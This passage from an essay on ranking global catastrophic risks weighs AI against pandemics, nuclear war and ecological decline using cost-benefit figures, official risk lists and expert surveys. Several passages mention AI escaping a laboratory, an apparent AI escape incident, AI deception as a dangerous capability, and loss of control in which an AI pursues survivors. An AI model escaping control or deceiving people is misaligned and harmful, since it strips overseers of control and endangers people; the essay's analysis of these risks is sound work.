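Chappell answers that Thorstad cannot simply treat his own sense of what is implausible as the default. People insure their homes against fires they don't expect, and Chappell finds it hard to be confident about what technology will be unable to do even a few centuries from now. This is a fair reply to anyone who gives the time of perils almost no chance, but does not show that the chance is as high as 1%.

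The risk also doesn't have to fall suddenly. A reader commenting on Chappell's essay worked out that a gradual decline would be enough. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 the next, 1/7 the one after, and so on. Humanity then has about a 4% chance of lasting 100 more centuries, compared with about 1 in 5 billion if the risk stays at 1/5. The expected number of future centuries has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, reaching only about 49 over the next million centuries. A gradual decline is more plausible than a sudden one, but it makes the future astronomically valuable only if later centuries are worth much more than ours or humanity lasts for an extremely long time.

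### Reasons that do not depend on distant generations

Some philosophers reject Parfit's starting point. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that creating extra people, however happy, does not make the world better, and David Benatar for the worry that our descendants might suffer. On Narveson's view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die and to the plans they cared about, and the absence of later generations makes it little or no worse.

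The interests of people alive now may still justify large efforts against extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. For example, American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. A measure that cut the chance of a disaster killing all 340 million Americans by 1 in 10,000 would therefore be worth about

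340 million × $13 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ $440 billion

This leaves out foreigners as well as future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot rely on the longtermist argument instead, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for slight reductions in risk.

Discounting is another way to limit the weight of distant generations. Some economists count future lives for less simply because they are in the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today matters as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now. Many philosophers find this hard to defend, since suffering is no milder when it happens later.

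A less controversial reason for discounting future benefits is that there may be nobody left to receive them. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this leaves humanity less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate.

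Present victims have a different kind of claim, based on justice. A country that has caused much of the warming has a duty to help repair the harm to islanders whose wells are turning salty, even if its money could prevent more expected deaths elsewhere.

But justice is also a reason not to impose a risk of extinction on people without their consent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compared the safety case for the particle collider in New York State with the rules on exposing the public to radiation. One team had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth in ten years was below 1 in 50 million and called this safe. Kent pointed out that a risk at that limit would still mean an expected 120 deaths. He calculated that the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a million billion per year to match the radiation rules,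 even with no value placed on future generations.

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is roughly 1 in 20,000 per year, about 50 billion times Kent's limit. The comparison is rough, because people might reasonably accept more risk from a technology that could cure diseases than from a physics experiment. Still, most of the people who would bear the risk from AI have had no say in it.

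Avoiding a risk of extinction can also require people alive now to give up more than money, such as the benefits of faster science. Clancy estimates that spending on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction were impossible, new biological dangers would have to kill roughly an extra 0.15% of humanity, or 12 million people, every year before faster science did more harm than good. The forecasts he uses are well below that, so only a risk to civilisation could justify slowing science.

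### Where the next dollar does most good

Danger alone doesn't show where to spend money. Many charities and researchers also ask how much good would come from solving a problem (its scale), how much progress extra work would make (its tractability), and how little others already spend on it (its neglectedness). One common version multiplies three quantities:

good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% increase in spending) × (% increase in spending per extra dollar)

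The last factor is large when few others work on a problem. The WHO estimates that the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of its target for 2025. An extra $10 million would raise that spending by about 0.26%, but would double the budget of a field with only $10 million.

Malaria cannot end humanity, so on danger alone it would come far below AI. Yet GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that bed nets save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. For AI, Thorstad quotes a suggestion by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected saving is

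8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 lives

On these figures, malaria comes first if we count only people alive today. But Greaves and MacAskill meant 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound. If the AI work reduced the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation and come first instead. The order therefore depends on a reduction in risk that nobody can measure, whereas the cost of saving a life with nets is estimated from trials.

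The case for funding AI safety research is somewhat stronger because the field is neglected. Spending on it outside the AI companies was probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, though nobody keeps a complete count. Researchers would presumably take the most promising projects first, so $1 billion would do less good per dollar than the first few million.

Present harms can be neglected too. The WHO attributes about 1.5 million deaths a year to lead exposure, more than twice as many as to malaria. Yet before 2024, foreign donors spent only about $15 million a year on reducing lead exposure in poor countries, less than 0.5% of the spending on malaria.

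### Measures that protect against several threats

Some measures, such as disease surveillance, help people now and also reduce the risk of a much larger disaster. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to have been paralysed, and health services offered a booster vaccine to the city's young children. Standard tests look for particular pathogens, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample. That could reveal an unfamiliar virus while most infected people still felt well, whether the virus came from an animal, an accident or a weapons programme.

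Wastewater sampling works best where many people share sewers or pass through the same airport. Much of eastern Congo, where Ebola is spreading, has no sewers to sample, so clinics and trusted local health workers matter more there. Early warnings also do little good if nobody acts on them.

A resilient food supply would help after a drought, a volcanic eruption, a war or a pandemic that stopped trade. Larger grain stores in poor importing countries and agreements to keep exports moving would also be useful in an ordinary bad year. For longer disasters, researchers have proposed foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. These foods would matter most after the largest kind of nuclear war, when the famine would last much longer than the world's grain stores. Nobody has tried to produce them quickly on the scale a famine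 would require.

Reducing AI's present harms may also make other catastrophes less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see this as a way to connect people who worry about AI's effects today with people who worry about extinction.

A measure that serves several purposes is not always the best one to fund. Bed nets do nothing against nuclear war or rising seas, but they are one of the cheapest known ways to save a life.

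## Should AI be ranked among the global catastrophic risks?

A hazard belongs on a list of global catastrophic risks if it could credibly cause serious harm worldwide, and AI qualifies under most definitions. How high it should rank is much less certain, because that depends on what counts as a catastrophe, how far ahead one looks, and how much weight one gives to a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

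### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but no leader of Meta did. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and a short statement might make this easier.

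The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk is weaker than many readers assumed. It gives no probability and does not rate AI as dangerous as nuclear war, although the headline of the press release put the two "on Scale" with each other. Someone who gave extinction from AI a 1% or a 50% chance could sign it. It also compares unlike things, setting extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war of any severity. The statement is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers want AI included among the global catastrophic risks, but it provides almost no evidence about where AI ranks among them.

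The press release doesn't explain why ecological decline was left out. Pandemics and nuclear war are introduced with "such as", as examples, so the omission doesn't imply that the signatories thought climate change unimportant. They may have wanted examples of sudden emergencies that governments already cooperate to prevent. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, cited international work on nuclear war as a model, and said that pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19. Another possible reason is that some people in the field, including Ord and Tallinn, think climate change is much less likely than AI to end humanity. That would be a reason to omit it from a list of likely causes of extinction, but not from a list of global catastrophic risks.

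Critics attacked the signatories' motives and priorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) had a headline asking whether the warning was a marketing ploy. AI companies can gain if customers believe their products are immensely powerful, or if strict rules burden smaller rivals. This is a reason to discount their executives' warnings, but it applies much less to Bengio, a university professor, or to Hinton, who had left Google that month so he could speak freely. TechTarget reported the objection that society should instead deal with existing harms, such as biased AI systems.

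Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Nobody has built it since, but his objection has weakened as AI agents have progressed from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take many hours. The objection is also too broad, because it would have excluded nuclear weapons from the list in 1940.

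### How official lists treat AI

Governments and international bodies disagree about AI partly because they list risks for different purposes. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The resulting report from RAND, an American research institute, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews published research on six hazards. Britain's National Risk Register, by contrast, helps officials and emergency services plan for disasters within the next few years.

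The other two lists come from opinion surveys. For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) questioned more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 136 countries. More than 1,300 people answered the survey for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

| List | What counts | Period | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide | 30 years | One of six hazards, with no ranking |
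| UK National Risk Register, 2025 | For the highest level of impact, more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or a cost of tens of billions of pounds | 2 years for deliberate attacks, 5 years for other events | A long-term "chronic" risk, outside the register's scoring |
| UN, 2024 | Significant harm to a large part of humanity and ecosystems | To 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Harm to a significant share of the world's output, people or natural resources | 2 years and 10 years | 30th of 33 over 2 years, 5th over 10 |

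Willis and colleagues included AI among their six hazards, although they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little data or rigorous modelling on which to base an estimate. For asteroids, by contrast, they could estimate that an object about 3 km across strikes roughly every 10 million years. They think AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, destabilise governments and essential services, and possibly leave people without power over their own future. They list ways to respond to and recover from the other five hazards, but consider this inapplicable to AI because nobody knows what path the disaster would take or how it would end.

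The British register first included AI in 2023. It classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security, so it does not score AI for likelihood and impact as it does sudden emergencies. It rates the impact of a pandemic as catastrophic and the chance of one within five years as 5 to 25%. The lack of a score is little evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the register is designed to help hospitals and fire services plan for the next five years and is not obviously suited to a hazard that may develop over decades.

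In the UN survey, "climate change inaction" ranked first, biodiversity decline sixth, a new pandemic twelfth, weapons of mass destruction sixteenth and AI seventeenth. But the scores, which combine likelihood and severity, are close together. Climate inaction scored 37.2, a new pandemic 32.1, weapons of mass destruction 31.1 and AI 31.0. The United Nations defines a global risk by its effect on a "large portion" of humanity and sets no number of deaths, so respondents could take the AI entry to mean anything from job losses to extinction.

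The same respondents were more worried about AI when they considered timing and preparation. About 42% expected it to seriously harm much of humanity between 2025 and 2031, the largest share for any risk, followed by a new pandemic at 41%. They thought international institutions were best prepared for climate change and worse prepared than average for AI. They answered in 2024, well before AI agents broke into real companies. According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, the UN published the results in July 2025 and committed to a second edition by December 2026.

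In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI ranks 25 places higher when the same respondents look ten years ahead instead of two, the largest rise of any risk. Environmental risks also rank higher over ten years, and IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* reports that they already dominated the ten-year ranking in the previous edition. Respondents judge how severe each risk would be, but most specialise in at most a few of the subjects, so the results are better evidence of what worries influential people than of what is dangerous.

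Even a precise threshold can give strange results. Willis and colleagues discuss one that counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion of damage. They point out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and heart and circulatory disease more than 20 million. Nobody lists these as global catastrophic risks, so the people who make such lists must mean something else, probably a new event that could bring civilisation down. That definition favours including AI and tends to exclude long-running harms such as air pollution. Willis and colleagues repeat a warning from Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković that it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

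### What 272 experts thought AI might do by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 dangers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each danger in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

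The experts gave 18 of the 24 dangers at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill in designing weapons, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to about 12%. Only five dangers stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

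These numbers are startling, so the definition of "catastrophic" matters. A danger counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

COVID-19 passes this test easily. Its reported deaths reached the threshold of a million in September 2020, about nine months after the first reports from Wuhan. The WHO's estimate of excess deaths by the end of 2021 is about 15 times that number, and lost output in the United States alone is about 80 times the financial threshold. Yet some definitions of a global catastrophe require the death of a tenth of humanity, and COVID-19 killed far fewer people than that.

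The financial threshold is especially low. Hurricane Katrina passed it in 2005, with about $125 billion of damage. The world economy produces $100 billion in roughly eight hours. At American agencies' rate of $13 million per death prevented, that sum is equivalent to

$100 billion ÷ $13 million ≈ 7,700 deaths

so the financial threshold is about 130 times easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths.

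Even ordinary electricity use might do enough damage to count as a catastrophe. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage. At that rate, the 180 million tonnes emitted each year to power data centres cause about $34 billion of damage, or more than $100 billion over three years. AI accounts for only part of this, and the experts may not have had this calculation in mind. But it may help explain why they put AI's environmental harm at 12% even with precautions, the same as weapons and cyberattacks.

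Combining the 18 figures would be a mistake. If each danger had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the dangers overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference and did not ask for an overall probability.

The study also acknowledges that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance that AI would kill 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These estimates do not contradict the study's figures, because they concern a death toll 800 times higher. The study supports the claim that AI could soon cause a disaster large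 enough for a government to plan for. It cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic or a nuclear war, because the experts rated only AI.

### An escaped virus or an escaped AI?

Noy and Uher compared AI with pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar storms, and ranked it first as both a global catastrophic and an existential risk. They left out nuclear war and climate change, so they did not rank AI first overall. Their ranking rests mainly on the Oxford survey of 2008 and on Ord's book, not on a new estimate. AI is the hardest of the four to predict, they say, because it has no history to extrapolate from. They found no estimates of what an AI catastrophe would cost society or of what preventing one would cost.

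How highly solar storms rank as a hazard depends on the size of the disaster being considered. In 1859 a burst of charged particles from the sun disrupted the telegraph system. A similar storm today could damage the large transformers in power grids and leave tens of millions of people without electricity for months. Noy and Uher cite estimates of the economic loss that mostly range from $0.5 trillion to about $3 trillion, although some engineers expect the grid to shut down briefly and recover. Researchers have usually put the annual chance of such a storm at about 1 in 100, but one study found it roughly ten times lower. A flare strong enough to destroy the ozone layer and threaten human survival may occur once in 20 million years. Solar storms therefore belong on any list of hazards that could cause $100 billion in losses, but near the bottom of a list of likely causes of extinction.

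The same distinction explains much of the disagreement between Noy and Uher and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz from September 2026, Etzioni compared an AI that escaped from a laboratory and killed millions with a virus that did the same. He said it was "no contest. The worry is the virus." He was talking about millions of deaths, apparently in the near future, whereas Noy and Uher relied on estimates of extinction over about a century.

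For a disaster of the size he describes, Etzioni has the better evidence. Viruses have escaped from laboratories, and epidemics have killed millions of people. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that the chance of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic within ten years could be as high as 27%, which would mean one such pandemic about every 32 years on average. This is the top of the estimated range, but the record does not rule it out, given the influenza of 1977 and perhaps COVID-19.

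Etzioni also said that "we are very far away" from an AI escape of that kind. This claim is harder to judge. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier came nowhere near causing millions of deaths, but it means that an AI escape is no longer hypothetical.

The superforecasters' estimates suggest that the order of AI and pathogens changes somewhere near a death toll of a tenth of humanity. They thought AI only slightly more likely than natural and engineered pathogens together to kill that many people by 2100, but far more likely to cause extinction. Etzioni's ranking and Noy and Uher's can therefore both be right, and a government would need both because it has to prepare for likely disasters as well as for extinction.

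Grouping hazards differently can also change a ranking. Broad and Metz report that Ord gave a pandemic a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, but that figure was only for engineered pandemics. His figure for natural ones was far lower. A reader who missed the difference might conclude that another virus like COVID-19 has a 3% chance of ending humanity.

### Why unfamiliar risks can feel larger

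James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". People drive more often than they fly, so they tend to think flying is more dangerous, though it is much safer. He said AI alarms people because they neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in experiments. In the best-known study, described by Paul Slovic in 1987, several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it twentieth. People rated a hazard as riskier if it inspired dread, meaning that it seemed uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Their views also depended on whether the hazard was new and poorly understood. Acting on such feelings can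 be dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they drove instead of flying.

We can show that fearing planes more than cars is a mistake by counting deaths per mile. There is no such count for an AI catastrophe, so we cannot tell from AI's unfamiliarity whether people fear it too much or too little. People sometimes exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, but they also neglect dangers they have never experienced, as most governments neglected pandemics before 2020. The UN survey fits the pattern of neglect better, since its respondents put two of the least familiar hazards, disasters caused by geoengineering and events in space, 26th and 28th out of 28. The risks they ranked highest were mostly ones they could already see, such as pollution and disinformation.

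Opinions about AI also change easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 audience members before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70% in roughly an hour. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

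For comparison, the median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend the talk, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote the study. But if a single conversation can move newcomers' estimates this far, surveys of people who have thought little about AI are a poor basis for ranking it. Support for the 2023 statement varies just as widely. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a 2023 poll, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, and 93% of this audience did before Soares spoke.

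Familiarity with the arguments could distort judgement too. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers fit every new event into a story about AI that they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an Oxford researcher, similarly complained that the terms of the debate predate the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. These complaints are a fair reason to doubt people who were certain from the start, but they do not apply to Hinton, who helped to invent deep learning and became seriously worried only in about 2023, after seeing what the new systems could do.

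### How the order changes with the criterion

The table ranks five threats, based on the evidence, on four criteria: how bad the worst possible outcome is, how strong the evidence of serious danger is, how much harm the threat has done so far and how hard the damage is to undo. The threat that rates highest on a criterion is ranked 1.

| Threat | Worst outcome | Quality of evidence | Harm to date | Difficulty of reversal |
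|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | **1** Extinction, because an AI might pursue survivors | **5** A few incidents, experiments and reasoning | **Joint 4** No mass deaths | **2** Perhaps impossible after a loss of control, but people can still switch off today's systems |
| Engineered pandemic | **2** Extinction unlikely but possible | **4** Weapons programmes and laboratory accidents | **Joint 4** No confirmed case | **3** Nobody could recall a pathogen that had spread in the wild |
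| Nuclear war | **3** Billions of deaths from famine | **3** Well-understood explosions, disputed soot | **3** Perhaps 200,000 deaths | **4** Soot clears within years and survivors can rebuild |
| Ecological decline | **4** Billions harmed, with cool regions still habitable | **2** Good measurements, poor knowledge of how societies would respond | **1** Millions of deaths a year | **1** Extinct species never return, and ice sheets take millennia |
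| Natural pandemic | **5** A large share of humanity dead | **1** Centuries of recorded epidemics | **2** Tens of millions of deaths since 1918 | **5** Farms and cities survive, and populations recover |

Some of these rankings are disputable. The superforecasters would swap nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the first column. If COVID-19 came from a modified virus, engineered pandemics would move up to third in the column for harm to date. Ecological decline ranks first in that column only because it includes pollution, to which a Lancet commission attributed about 9 million deaths in 2019. Counting only deaths from climate change would put natural pandemics first.

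AI ranks first in the first column and last in the second, and natural pandemics do the reverse. People who put AI at the top are usually ranking by the worst possible outcome, while those who put it near the bottom are usually ranking by evidence or harm to date.

Adding up each threat's four ranks gives ecological decline 8, AI 12.5, nuclear war and natural pandemics 13 each, and engineered pandemics 13.5, with a lower total meaning greater concern. The last four are too close to separate. AI would come first only if the worst outcome had more than two and a half times as much weight as each of the other criteria. That weighting would suit someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival, but perhaps not someone who cares mainly about people alive today. The totals also treat every step between ranks as equal, though pollution has killed far more people than nuclear weapons have.

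There is a good argument against weighting the columns equally. A hazard that has killed many people leaves plenty of evidence, so counting both harm to date and quality of evidence favors familiar hazards twice. Past deaths also cannot be prevented. Without the column for harm to date, ecological decline has 7 points and AI has 8. If the evidence column is also removed, AI comes first with 3 points against 5.

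A ranking should still take some account of evidence, because evidence affects what a government can usefully do. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans for well-understood hazards and research for poorly understood ones. A government following this approach could put AI near the top of its list for research while still keeping it near the bottom of its list for emergency supplies.
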